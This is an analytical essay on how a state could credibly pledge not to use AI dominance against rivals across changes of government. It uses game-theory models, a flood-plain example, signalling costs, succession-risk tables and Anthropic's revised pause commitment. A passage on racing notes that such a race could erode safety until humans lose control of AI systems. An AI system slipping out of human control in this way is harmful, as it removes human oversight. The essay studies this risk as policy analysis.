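# Keeping a state's long-term AI pledges when its governments change

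## The pledge, and two reasons it may not be kept

A pledge of restraint is a state's promise not to use superior artificial intelligence (AI) to impose its rule or values on other states and peoples. The situation it covers does not exist yet, but several American companies aim to build systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks, and some strategists think the first country to have such systems could gain overwhelming power over the others. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries, years ahead, that it would leave them alone even if nothing forced it to. They are looking for what game theorists call a credible commitment, a promise that others believe because the promiser will have an interest in keeping it or will be unable to break it. Such a commitment is difficult to make because the people who make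 the promise may well not be the people who have to keep it.

### A sample pledge

A pledge of restraint could run like this:

> This state will not use artificial intelligence, whoever built it, or any weapon or technique that AI helped develop, to overthrow the government of another state, take its territory, or force or trick its people into adopting our laws, institutions or beliefs. We owe this to every state, friendly or hostile, and every later government will owe it too. The promise has no end date. It does not limit defence against armed attack.

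The state makes the pledge, through whichever government is in office. The words "whoever built it" matter because in the United States private companies are doing the most to develop powerful AI. Patell and Guest point out that a government could buy dangerous capabilities from independent firms, and that foreign officials may not distinguish those firms from the state anyway. After AlphaGo, a program from the Alphabet subsidiary DeepMind, reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly linked the company's abilities to American state power.

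The sample pledge covers every state but is meant mainly for hostile ones. Patell and Guest limit their version to adversaries and to survival. They want the United States to forswear "trampling", by which they mean using dominance to undermine a country's very existence. The sample pledge goes further because a stronger country can rewrite another's constitution and schoolbooks while leaving it its borders and its seat at the United Nations.

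A pledge with a fixed term might expire just as the advantage arrives. But Patell and Guest note that rivals who expect to catch up need reassurance only until they do. A promise that would probably hold for fifteen years might therefore be enough for them. A lasting advantage requires an equally lasting promise, so the sample has no end date.

An invasion, a strike that disarms a rival, or a cyber-attack on a power grid accompanied by a demand for a new constitution would clearly breach the pledge. Growing richer than everyone else or refusing to sell advanced chips would not. Covert influence is harder to classify. American law defines covert action as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while the government's role stays hidden. Secretly using an AI system to swing a foreign election would fit that definition, and the victims might never be sure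 it had happened. The exception for defence is another weakness. The United States partly justified its 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear programme as the defence of another nation, and Patell and Guest observe that a government could justify trampling in the same way. Drafters can narrow the exception, but the narrower it is, the harder the pledge becomes for a cautious government to sign.

Washington and Beijing have so far discussed two other arrangements, neither of which limits what the stronger country may do to the weaker. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November 2026 that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks recorded the agreement, so a successor who wanted to honour it would have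 no text to consult. The two governments also have a dialogue on "superintelligence", which The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes as an exchange of testing practices and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents.

### What AI dominance would be

AI dominance means a lead in AI so large that no other state could punish or resist the leader. Strategists usually call this a decisive strategic advantage, which Patell and Guest define as the ability to get one's way "across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely. Officials use "dominance" more loosely. Quaranto, in an article on the AI arms race, quotes the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, who in January 2026 announced a strategy to "accelerate America's military AI dominance". A state can be well ahead militarily in Hegseth's sense and still have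 every reason to fear retaliation.

Specialists dispute whether the stronger condition is possible, and much of the dispute concerns nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a country able to destroy its attacker's cities after absorbing a first strike does not have to obey the attacker, however good the attacker's software. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects further grounds for doubt. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat even a superhuman AI's attempts to find submarines or shoot down every missile, and other analysts expect spies to pass any breakthrough to the other side before long.

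The opposite case rests on speed and cost. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) forecasts that AI-assisted research could cut the cost of military hardware to about a tenth by the mid-2030s, and that the leader could then build the means of a disarming strike faster than a weaker state could build countermeasures. As an example of how slow defence can be, *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) cites the first American Columbia-class submarine, on which work formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Even if Fearon is right that countermeasures exist, he may be wrong about whether anyone can build them in time. The formal model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes, rather than shows, that the country that comes second to human-level AI has no credible second strike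 left, which Winter-Levy doubts.

None of this is settled, but a state can design a pledge before it is, because rivals will react to what they fear.

### Houses on a flood plain

One reason to doubt a pledge comes from economics. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) argued that a government does not do best by choosing, at each moment, whatever policy is best from then on, even if it knows exactly how its actions work and its aims never change. The official background paper to their 2004 Nobel Prize in economics treats this as the article's key insight.

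Their simplest example is a flood plain. Society would be better off if nobody built there, but once houses are there, they are worth protecting with dams and levees. If people knew that the government would never build levees, they would live elsewhere. But they know it will build levees to protect any houses there. So unless a law forbids it, people build the houses and the army's engineers build the levees.

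Suppose, to use invented figures, that living by the river is worth 20 to householders, that levees cost the public 50, and that unprotected houses would suffer 80 in flood damage. An empty plain scores 0, houses with levees score 20 − 50 = −30, and houses without them score 20 − 80 = −60, so the best plan is to leave the plain empty. Once people have built, however, the government can only choose between −30 and −60, so it builds the levees. Householders who foresee this build houses, gain their 20 and leave the public to pay for the levees. Society ends up at −30 instead of 0, even though neither the householders nor the government made a mistake.

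In the 1977 example, the government makes no announcement. People build on the flood plain because they foresee that the government will want to protect them later, and a declaration would not change that. Retellings often add one, in which the government says it will not protect the plain, people build anyway, and it then protects them. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* gives the remedy as a rule, "no flood relief, period", which works only if the government cannot drop the rule during a flood.

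Economists call this time inconsistency: the policy that is best to announce today is no longer best to carry out when the time comes. Kydland and Prescott also give it a compact form. Let social welfare S depend on people's decisions x₁ and x₂ in two periods and on the policies π₁ and π₂. People choose x₁ with an eye to the π₂ that they expect. A government that picks π₂ when the second period arrives treats x₁ as a settled fact. A government that could fix π₂ in advance would also count this term:

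(∂X₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)]

The first factor measures how much the expected later policy changes people's earlier decisions. The bracket measures how much those earlier decisions affect welfare, both directly and through people's later decisions. The two governments choose the same policy only if one of these is zero.

In a pledge of restraint, rival states take the place of the householders. The first factor becomes how much an expected breach changes rivals' conduct today, and the bracket becomes what that conduct is worth to the promiser. If rivals might start a war, both are large. But once the rivals have held back and the promiser has become dominant, the promiser can no longer affect their earlier conduct, so the term drops out of the calculation. Kydland and Prescott stress that this can happen even when later policymakers are not short-sighted and weigh the whole future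 correctly, because nothing makes them weigh what people once expected of them.

The comparison makes the pledge look stronger than it is in one respect. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, remarks that the 1977 result was surprising because the problem appears even in a society whose households all have the same tastes. Rival states do not share an objective, and they dread the breach that households would welcome.

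Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone can see when they are broken, and institutions that make the rules slow to change "in all but emergency situations". They applied their argument to inflation, and it later supported the case for independent central banks. In a pledge of restraint, the exception for emergencies would need careful scrutiny, since a government close to dominance could probably find grounds to declare one.

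### The same leader, and a different one

Kydland and Prescott hold the government's aims fixed. Real governments change theirs, and Patell and Guest accordingly separate two problems.

The power shift problem is that the consequences that restrain a state now may be too mild to restrain it once it is dominant. For example, a president who has always wanted a hostile neighbour's regime gone might sign a pledge of restraint because trying to topple it would lose her country several cities and most of its trade. Eight years later, she is still in office and still wants the regime gone. But her country now has defences that stop the neighbour's missiles and an economy so large that sanctions would barely affect it, so trying to topple the regime would do her country little harm.

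The type shift problem is that the people who decide, or their aims, may change after the promise is made. In game theory, a player's "type" is its hidden characteristics, here the strength of its wish to exploit dominance. For example, a prime minister who signed the pledge out of conviction and would keep it whatever the consequences might lose an election to a candidate who campaigned on freeing the neighbour's people from their rulers. The election changes neither the military balance nor the text of the pledge, but the new prime minister puts a far higher value on what the pledge forbids.

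A real case may mix the two. Patell and Guest mention the adage that absolute power corrupts absolutely. The president in the first example might come to want more because more is within reach, and her aims would then have changed even though the same person held office. Rivals have little reassurance on this point, because no official has ever held such power, so no one's record shows how they would behave with it.

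Anyone designing a pledge needs to distinguish the two problems because a remedy for one can miss the other. To guard against a power shift, the designer needs costs for breaking the pledge that stay large after the state becomes dominant. Patell and Guest build a signalling model around the comparison between those costs and the gains from breaking it. To guard against a type shift, the designer also has to consider who takes office and what they can do there, because a cost that would deter today's cabinet may not deter one that wants those gains more. A state can undergo a type shift without ever becoming dominant, or a power shift under a single unchanging ruler.

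### The state that promises and the government that complies

Under international law, a treaty binds the state, so a new government inherits it whether it won an election or took power by force. Governments can withdraw where the treaty allows it, but until they do, the obligation stands. Even while the treaty is in force, though, compliance depends on the officials in power at the time, and no court or coalition could do much to enforce the law against a dominant state.

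The United States, for example, has already made China promises of this general kind. Patell and Guest cite the UN Charter and the Shanghai Communiqué, the 1972 joint statement, as public pledges to respect other countries' sovereignty. Another such pledge would add little unless it made later governments more likely to comply.

Succession is any change in who governs. After an election (or a death or resignation in office, with an orderly replacement), the pledge passes to people who may have campaigned against it, but who took office under rules and usually expect to leave under them. A coup brings in people who have just broken the most important domestic rules, so they are unlikely to have much respect for the others. Generational change is more gradual. Voters and officials who remember why the state made the promise retire and die, and their replacements may hold different values without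 anyone having decided to abandon the old ones. Kydland and Prescott touch on this last case when they discuss earlier work by the economist Robert Pollak, in which plans go wrong because each generation has its own preferences.

Rivals react to a change of government before the new government acts. Kydland and Prescott noted that a change of administration alters people's expectations at once, and therefore their present decisions. A foreign ministry that sees a change of government coming in the opinion polls will trust a pledge less even before the election.

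### Why belief matters before anyone is dominant

Political leaders have given their rivals reason to worry. *AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites the claim in the current US National Security Strategy that AI "will decide the future of military power" alongside Vladimir Putin's 2017 warning that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Military planners in other countries have to take such statements seriously, even if their own engineers think dominance is a fantasy.

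One response is to strike first. Rendall and colleagues note that states have gone to war when they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage, but they give reasons to doubt that this would happen over AI. Officials may dismiss superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, as science fiction. Cyber-attacks might not stop a rival's programme, and the two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. Yet Rendall and colleagues think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba, if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Estimates of the danger vary widely, with Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of those Patell and Guest cite and Zachary Burdette and his co-authors at the low end.

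Racing takes less boldness than going to war and seems the more likely response. A government that expects the pledge to be broken has a reason to build faster and test less. Rendall and colleagues fear that such a race would weaken safety practices on every side until humans lost all control of the systems, in which case the winner's pledge would not matter.

A pledge can help without making rivals certain. Rivals do not know whether dominance is possible, whether the state making the pledge will reach it, or whether that state would abuse it. Patell and Guest argue that more confidence about abuse alone may keep rivals below the point at which they would attack. If, to use invented figures, the three probabilities are 50, 50 and 40 per cent, a rival faces a 10 per cent chance of the worst outcome, and a pledge that halves the chance of abuse reduces this to 5 per cent. But the chance of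 abuse depends on whichever government is in office when dominance arrives, so the sincerity of the leader who signs can lower it only so far.

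## Check whether the pledge still pays once dominance is secured

To study the power shift problem alone, suppose the leader who signed the pledge is still in office, with the same aims, when her state secures dominance. Whether she keeps the pledge then depends on whether doing so still serves those aims.

### The signalling game

Patell and Guest study this case with a game, which they adapt from earlier models by James Fearon and another political scientist, Robert Powell. State A is on its way to dominance and State B is its rival. A belongs to one of two types. A restrained A would gain nothing by dominating B, and an aggressive A would gain an amount V_D. A knows its own type, but B can only estimate the odds. The game has three moves:

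1. A chooses a signal of restraint, such as a public pledge, that carries a cost m.
2. B sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war. War costs each side c and ends the game.
3. If B has held back, A becomes dominant and decides whether to use its dominance against B. If it does, B loses V_B, which is more than c. If it doesn't, both states score zero.

B therefore prefers peace to war and war to being dominated. Both types of A want to avoid the war, so both want B to believe they are restrained.

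The effect of the signal depends on when A pays m and on whether A can avoid paying it. Patell and Guest borrow a classification from Kai Quek, who distinguishes four kinds of cost. An aggressive A gets these payoffs:

| Kind of cost | When A pays m | If B attacks | If A dominates B | If A keeps the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the pledge | −c | V_D − m | 0 |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever happens later | −c − m | V_D − m | −m |
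| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | −c | V_D − m | −m |
| Reducible cost | At once, with a refund if it keeps the pledge | −c − m | V_D − m | 0 |

Suppose dominating B is worth V_D = 50 to A, and A has tied its hands by accepting a penalty m if it breaks its pledge (the figures here are invented). If m is 40, domination still leaves A with 50 − 40 = 10. That is better than the 0 it gets for keeping its word, so an aggressive A breaks the pledge. If m is 60, domination leaves A with −10, and even an aggressive A leaves B alone. In general, m must be at least V_D for the pledge to hold.

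When m is large enough, both types of A sign and comply. B still can't tell which type it faces, but it doesn't need to, because an aggressive A will behave like a restrained one. When m is too small, an aggressive A will sign, wait until it is dominant and then break the pledge. B can foresee this, so it learns nothing from the signature and has to rely on what it already believed about A.

### Why paying in advance proves nothing

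Money that a state spends now to prove its sincerity, and can't recover, doesn't change its incentive to dominate later. For example, A could build and equip a large research institute in B's capital at an unrecoverable cost of 20. When dominance arrives, an aggressive A would get 50 − 20 = 30 from domination and −20 from restraint. The gap is still 50, the same as if A had spent nothing.

The spending could still be useful if a restrained state were the only kind willing to do it, but in this game an aggressive state is willing to spend more. A restrained A will pay at most 30 to avoid a war that would cost it 30. An aggressive A will pay up to 80, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to gain 50 later. B therefore learns nothing from seeing A pay a price that a restrained state would accept, because an aggressive one would pay it too.

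In the theory of threats, sunk costs often carry information. A government that mobilises its army at great expense shows that it cares about the dispute, since an indifferent government wouldn't bother. But a state that promises restraint can't reassure B by showing how much it cares about the prize, because the state that cares most is the one B fears.

Instalment costs fail for the same reason. If A agrees to pay for a foreign inspectorate every year, and must go on paying whether or not it dominates B, the payments do not affect that choice. Patell and Guest add that sunk costs could still help hold a leader to a promise, because voters may be angrier if the leader breaks it after spending heavily on it.

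Reducible costs do better. They work like a deposit and, as with tying hands, the deposit must be worth at least V_D to the state that would forfeit it. Escrow, in which an outside party holds the assets, is the obvious way to arrange this.

In one special case, a pledge can reveal A's type. An aggressive A may worry that B will catch up if it leaves its dominance unused. Patell and Guest represent this worry as a loss r that only the aggressive type suffers when it holds back. If r is at least c, and m is at least V_D + c, an aggressive A would rather fight now than sign. With the figures above, r would have to be at least 30 and m at least 80. B could then trust an A that signed but would attack one that refused, so separating the types would mean war with the aggressive one. If r is below c, the worry only raises the m needed to support the pledge. If r is 20, for example, an aggressive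 A will sign but will keep its word only if m is at least 70.

### What lost trust is worth

Only reputation backs a public pledge that has no deposit behind it. Patell and Guest doubt that this is enough, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit. Patell and Guest also cite a survey experiment from which Takei (2025) concludes that reputational costs can make assurances credible, but no experiment can put its subjects in charge of a dominant state. Foreign governments can punish a state for breaking its promise only if they have something that state still wants. If AI had made the economy twenty times larger, a trillion-dollar fine would take a twentieth as large a share of national income.

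A standard result about repeated games shows what reputation has to be worth. Suppose that breaking the pledge brings a one-off gain g. From the next period on, the state loses L in every period because others no longer trust it: they refuse its treaties, avoid its technology and shelter its enemies. Let d be the weight that the leader gives to the next period compared with this one. The total loss is then dL + d²L + d³L and so on, which adds up to dL/(1 − d). Keeping the promise pays if

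g ≤ dL/(1 − d)

With g = 10, d = 0.9 and L = 2, the right-hand side is 18, and the leader keeps the promise. If dominance makes the state less dependent on others and L falls to 0.5, the right-hand side drops to 4.5, and the leader breaks the promise. At these values of g and d, the leader keeps the promise only if L stays above about 1.1.

The leader's chance of staying in power also affects whether she keeps the promise. Suppose L is still 2, but she has only a 50 per cent chance of governing in the next period and doesn't care what happens after she leaves. The weight d falls from 0.9 to 0.45, the right-hand side falls to about 1.6, and she breaks the promise. The prospect of being replaced is enough to make her do so, even though no type shift has happened yet. To hold her to the promise at that value of d, the loss of trust, L, would have to exceed 12 per period. A leader who does care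 about her country after she leaves office would have a d closer to 0.9, so rivals have reason to consider what she values as well as how long she will stay in power.

The right-hand side of this condition can serve as m in the signalling game. In the example, it was 18 while the state still depended on others, far below a V_D of 50. A prize that large would therefore outweigh reputation even before dominance weakened reputation's effect.

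In the extreme case, L is zero. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Repetition doesn't help, however much they value the future, because the one who trusts too long is dead and can't retaliate. A conquered state is in much the same position, and under AI dominance its allies couldn't retaliate either.

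One solution is to ensure that no single breach can be decisive. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a deal in which two powers grow in step and each retaliates against small violations by the other. It would work if each could observe the other's strength, neither could win in a single move, and both were patient. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty followed a similar logic by limiting defences so that both superpowers remained vulnerable. Forethought concedes that a state might secretly amass the technology it needs to break away. If the arrangement did work, neither power would become dominant, so it would replace a pledge of restraint rather than help a state keep one.

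### Deals made before anyone knows who will win

Two rival powers would both sincerely want a binding pledge while neither knows which of them will dominate. Suppose each has an even chance of ending up with all of the world's future resources or none of them, and each government's satisfaction is the square root of its percentage share, so that each extra point adds a little less than the one before. The gamble is then worth half of √100, or 5. Any guaranteed share above 25% is better, because its square root is more than 5. An equal split gives each side a satisfaction of about 7.1, so both should be keen to sign.

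Forethought's example makes the case look even stronger. Each power holds 10 units of resources today and would hold 10,000 if it became dominant or 1 if the other did. If a government values its holdings by their order of magnitude (logarithmic utility), an even chance of either outcome is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 100 units, while an equal split would give it 5,000.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the United States and China would each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of future power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having everything. Each could therefore agree to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits, whoever won. A pledge of restraint is a modest version of this deal, in which the loser at least keeps its sovereignty.

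A deal gets harder to reach as the likely winner becomes clearer. In the square-root example, a power with an 80 per cent chance of winning would insist on more than 64 per cent of the total, while its rival would accept anything above 4 per cent, so there is still plenty of room for a deal. A leader certain to win would insist on the whole total, which leaves no room. Other considerations can keep a leader interested for longer. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) finds that a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning the race may still gain by joining a treaty enforced partly through computer chips, given plausible values for the prize and for the danger that the race ends in catastrophe. The weaker side could also offer the leader concessions.

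This argument depends on governments disliking risk. If a government valued every percentage point equally, a guaranteed 50 percent would be worth as much to it as an even chance of 100 percent or nothing, and its only reason to sign would be to avoid the losses from racing and fighting. A ruler who thinks history will judge him only on total victory might value the last points more than the first, and so prefer to gamble.

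Even a government that dislikes risk can gain by breaking the deal once it becomes dominant. Suppose it agreed to an equal split and then won. Sharing now gives it √50, about 7.1, while keeping everything gives it √100, which is 10. The uncertainty that made the deal attractive has gone, so, as in the flood plain problem, the government does better by breaking its pledge. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that once superintelligence exists, the winner no longer has an incentive to share.

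### Why the loser may not wait to find out

Fearon shows how this difficulty can cause a war between states that understand each other perfectly. Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period, and each values the next period at 0.9 times the current one, so the prize is worth 10 over all periods. If they fought today, A would have a 50 per cent chance of winning, and the winner would take the prize for good. From the next period on, A's chance will be 90 per cent. War would reduce B's payoff by 0.5.

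Once A is stronger, it will demand as much as B would give up without a fight. In Fearon's model that is 0.95 of the prize in each period, which leaves B with 0.05. Even if A gave B the entire prize in the first period to make up for this, B would get only 1 + 0.45 = 1.45 in total. B can expect 4.5 from attacking now (half of 10, minus the cost of the war), so it attacks.

The war is a waste, since an equal split for ever would give each side 5, which is more than either can expect from fighting. A would gladly promise that split and B would gladly accept it, but both know that A will be able to demand 0.95 next period and that nobody can stop it. B fears the peace terms it will have to accept when A is strong, not an invasion.

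Fearon's historical example is 1914, when German and Austrian leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have liked to promise not to press too hard in the Balkans once it was stronger, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He claims only that this fear made Berlin more willing to risk a war, not that it caused the war by itself.

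The size of the shift in power matters a great deal. If A's chance of winning rose only to 55 per cent, A would later demand 0.6 of the prize, and it could avoid war by giving B everything in the first period. B would then get 4.6 in total, slightly more than the 4.5 it expects from war. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues more generally that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and fights over strategic territory. His earlier work had found the same mechanism in Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's model of coups and transitions to democracy within countries.

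*Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (Acemoglu, 2003) explains why domestic politics has this problem. The Coase theorem holds that people who can bargain freely and rely on their contracts will reach an efficient outcome, whoever starts out with the legal rights. Acemoglu argues that this fails in politics because no court stands above the ruler to enforce a contract. If a ruler's policy does more harm than good, the people it harms could pay him to change it, and everyone would be better off. But a ruler who keeps his power can take the payment and carry on as before, and one who gives up his power first can't be sure that anyone will pay him. Likewise, B could offer to pay a dominant A to leave it alone, but it would have no way to hold A to the bargain.

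A pledge is easier to believe if power shifts slowly, or if the rising state gives up some of its new strength as it rises. Fearon notes that great powers did something similar when they let rivals take compensating territory. Reassurances from the rising state's leaders don't address the problem, because in Fearon's model nobody doubts their present intentions.

### If dominance is doubtful or brief

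Everything so far assumes that A becomes dominant for certain and stays dominant. Patell and Guest call this the most challenging setting, and they think the real setting will be easier.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it produced a very rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability and undermined nuclear deterrence. If capabilities improved gradually, other states could start their own projects and keep up. If rivals could see early on that a project was heading for dominance, they could threaten or attack it before it got there. These conditions fit Powell's argument, because the rapid shift that would make dominance possible is also the kind that makes promises break down. Sceptics who expect slow progress therefore have less need of a pledge and would find one easier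 to keep.

A leader may have reason to keep a pledge even if she thinks dominance is possible. In Forethought's example, a power that honours an equal split has 5,000 units. If it breaks the deal, it will have 10,000 if it succeeds and perhaps 1 if it fails, for example because some of its rival's missiles survive. With logarithmic utility, breaking the deal is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below about 7.5 per cent. With square-root utility, and nothing left after a failure, the threshold is about 29 per cent. So the caution that makes a government want the deal also makes it more reluctant to break it. This is probably the best reason to hope that a cautious leader would keep her word. It is less reassuring about a bold leader, and any leader would estimate the chance of failure herself, advised by people who had just won a technological race and might be overconfident.

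Dominance might also be temporary. In the earlier example, with g = 10, d = 0.9 and L = 2, a state that breaks its promise might lose nothing while it is dominant, then lose 2 per period afterwards. If dominance lasts five periods, those later losses are worth about 10.6 today, slightly more than the gain of 10, so the state still does better by keeping the promise. If dominance lasts six periods, they are worth about 9.6, and the state does better by breaking it. These assumptions favor the pledge, because they include that the victims survive, remember and recover the means to retaliate, and that longer domination brings no larger gain.

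Real rivals would also have to guess how much domination is worth to the promiser. In the signalling game, B knows how much an aggressive A would gain, so a penalty just below V_D does no good. If B instead thinks the gain is equally likely to be 20, 40, 60 or 80, it will see a 50% chance that a penalty of 50 would deter A. That might be enough to prevent a war, even though the penalty would not deter the most ambitious leader B can imagine. Patell and Guest therefore recommend combining several measures, none of which would be adequate alone. The same uncertainty means that a pledge can prevent war for years and still fail once the promiser becomes dominant.

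Finally, a dominant state would still suffer from a reputation for tyranny. Patell and Guest point out that a dominant United States could either rule as a hated hegemon or outgrow everyone else and be admired. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that advanced AI might create such abundance that the gains from a slightly larger share would look trivial. If so, V_D would be small, because it measures what domination adds to the prosperity the state could have had anyway. But leaders don't only want wealth. A president who believes a neighbouring regime is evil, or that it will one day build a rival superintelligence, would not regard a doubled national income as a substitute for removing it. Patell and Guest conclude that the remaining reputational harm is probably too small to make a pledge credible by itself.

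### Anthropic's pause commitment

The AI company Anthropic withdrew an important promise without any change of leaders. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in 2023 under chief executive Dario Amodei, committed it to pause the development of more powerful models if its safeguards were not adequate. In February 2026, with Amodei still in charge, the company replaced the policy with a version without this commitment (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026).

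Anthropic's main stated reason was that a pause by one company would not make the world safer if the others carried on. It argued that the least careful developers would then set the pace, and the paused company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced systems. It also said that no single company could be expected to meet some of the strictest safeguards without industry-wide coordination, and that the political climate had become less favourable to regulation.

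Anthropic was not dominant, and its reasons for revising its promise concerned the strength of its competitors. In the model's terms, the gain from breaking the promise had grown because rivals were moving quickly, and the penalty was any loss of reputation. The company had also written the promise into a document it could revise itself, so it could escape the promise without breaking the policy. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A state's pledge of restraint has to hold in the opposite situation, when the state is so far ahead that nobody else can penalize it for changing its mind.

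## Estimate the chance that a new government breaks it

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment without changing its leaders. A government's pledge also has to survive changes of leader, so a rival that trusts the leader who signed it still has to guess who will hold her office when the state becomes dominant. Patell and Guest model this problem in the final appendix of their paper by adding one number, p, to the signalling game. It is the probability that a restrained State A turns aggressive after it signs and before it decides whether to use its dominance.

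### How much risk a rival will accept

State B compares two losses. If it starts a preventive war, it loses c for certain. If it holds back, it loses V_B with probability p, because A has turned aggressive and dominates it. Otherwise it loses nothing. Its expected loss from waiting is therefore pV_B, and it holds back only if that is no more than c:

p ≤ c/V_B

Suppose B would lose 20 in a war and 100 if it were dominated. B then holds back as long as it puts the chance of an aggressive turn at 20% or less. These numbers are illustrative, as are the other probabilities in the worked examples below. No foreign ministry could measure either loss with any precision.

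The limit depends heavily on what B expects from a war. If B thinks a war would destroy most of its cities, c might be 80, and B would tolerate a pledge it barely believed. Doubt about whether A will become dominant also raises the limit. If B thinks A has only an even chance of dominance, its expected loss from waiting halves and the limit rises from 20% to 40%. Doubt about A's present leader lowers the risk of a later change that B can accept. If B thinks there is a 10% chance that she is already aggressive, that accounts for half of the 20%, and the chance that a restrained A will turn aggressive can't exceed about 11%.

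A pledge that meets this condition prevents a war, but it may still be broken. B doesn't fight because war looks worse than a 19% chance of being dominated, but it still faces that chance. A government that signs because it thinks domination is wrong should want a much lower risk than one just low enough to keep B from fighting.

### Adding up the successions

A pledge with no end date has to survive many successions. If each new government has a 5% chance of breaking it, the chance that it lasts through four successions is 0.95⁴, or about 81.5%. The total risk of a breach is then 18.5%, just within B's limit. A fifth succession raises the risk to 22.6%, above the limit.

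| Breach risk per succession | After 2 | After 4 | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| 2.2% | 4.4% | 8.5% | 10.5% | 19.9% |
| 5% | 9.8% | 18.5% | 22.6% | 40.1% |
| 10% | 19.0% | 34.4% | 41.0% | 65.1% |

For the total risk over ten successions to stay within 20%, the risk at each can be at most about 2.2%. Few people could tell a 2% risk from a 5% risk by studying a country's politics, yet over ten successions a 2% risk at each gives a total that B can accept, while a 5% risk gives a 40% chance that the pledge fails.

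The table assumes that the risk at one succession doesn't depend on what happened at the others, which is doubtful. Dependence can slightly lower the total risk. Suppose nobody knows whether the country's political culture favors keeping such promises, so the risk is equally likely to be 1% at every succession or 9% at every succession. The average risk per succession is still 5%, but the total over ten successions is 35% instead of 40%, because more of the failures would come after the pledge had already been broken.

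If the risk instead starts at 5% and grows by five percentage points at each succession, the total after four successions is 42%, more than double the figure in the table. The risk could rise because voters forget why the state made the promise, or because one candidate's threat to drop it makes the next candidate's threat sound normal. Patell and Guest add that rivals may expect aims to drift towards aggression as dominance gets closer, so the risk would be largest at the end.

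The table overstates the risk in the years before dominance, though. It counts the pledge as lost once any government abandons it, but an aggressive government that can't yet dominate anyone may lose the next election. Suppose each succession has a 5% chance of turning a restrained state aggressive and a 25% chance of turning an aggressive one back. After four successions, the chance that an aggressive government is in office is 12.7%, and it never rises above 16.7%. This is closer to what p measures in the appendix, since B loses only if A is aggressive on the day it can act. Once A is dominant, the table applies in full, because a single government can do something its successors can't undo.

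### Which successors would actually break it

The appendix's argument has a gap. Patell and Guest start from the case in which the penalty m is at least V_D, so even an aggressive A complies. If a restrained leader is replaced by an aggressive one who faces the same penalty and would gain the same amount from breaking the agreement, she complies too, and B has no reason to attack even if p is 90%. The appendix also assumes that B can infer from the signature that A is restrained, but B can't infer this when both types sign.

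A change of leader therefore matters only if the successor values domination at more than m, or if she doesn't bear all of m herself. Patell and Guest make a similar point when they say that the costs imposed by a signal may no longer constrain decision-makers once dominance is achieved. The inequality still works if p is the probability that the successor's gain exceeds the cost she herself would bear.

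Suppose that, of every hundred plausible successors, 85 would gain nothing from domination, ten would gain 40 and five would gain 70. If whoever breaks the pledge faces a penalty of 60, only the five who would gain 70 would break it, so the breach risk is 5% and B can tolerate four successions. Now suppose that half of the penalty is personal embarrassment to the leader who made the pledge. A successor then faces a penalty of only 30, so the ten who would gain 40 would break the pledge too. The risk rises to 15%, though the successors are no more aggressive, and B can tolerate only one succession.

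Penalties that fall on a leader personally are easy to create, but they may not bind her successor. A president who promised restraint in a televised speech would look foolish if she abandoned it, and voters who dislike inconsistency might punish her. An opponent who won by attacking the promise would look inconsistent if he kept it. By contrast, the state would forfeit a deposit held abroad whichever leader broke the pledge. The designer of a pledge should ask who would bear each penalty after the signer's party lost an election.

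### Punishing the leader or punishing the state

Foreign governments have some choice about whom to punish for a broken pledge. In *Punishing the Prince* (2008), the political scientists Fiona McGillivray and Alastair Smith study punishment aimed at the individual leader. Other states refuse to cooperate with a leader who has cheated them and resume cooperation once someone else replaces her. Citizens who lose trade or loans then have a reason to remove her. Leaders therefore have more to fear from cheating in a democracy, where citizens can easily remove them, than in an autocracy, where removing them is dangerous.

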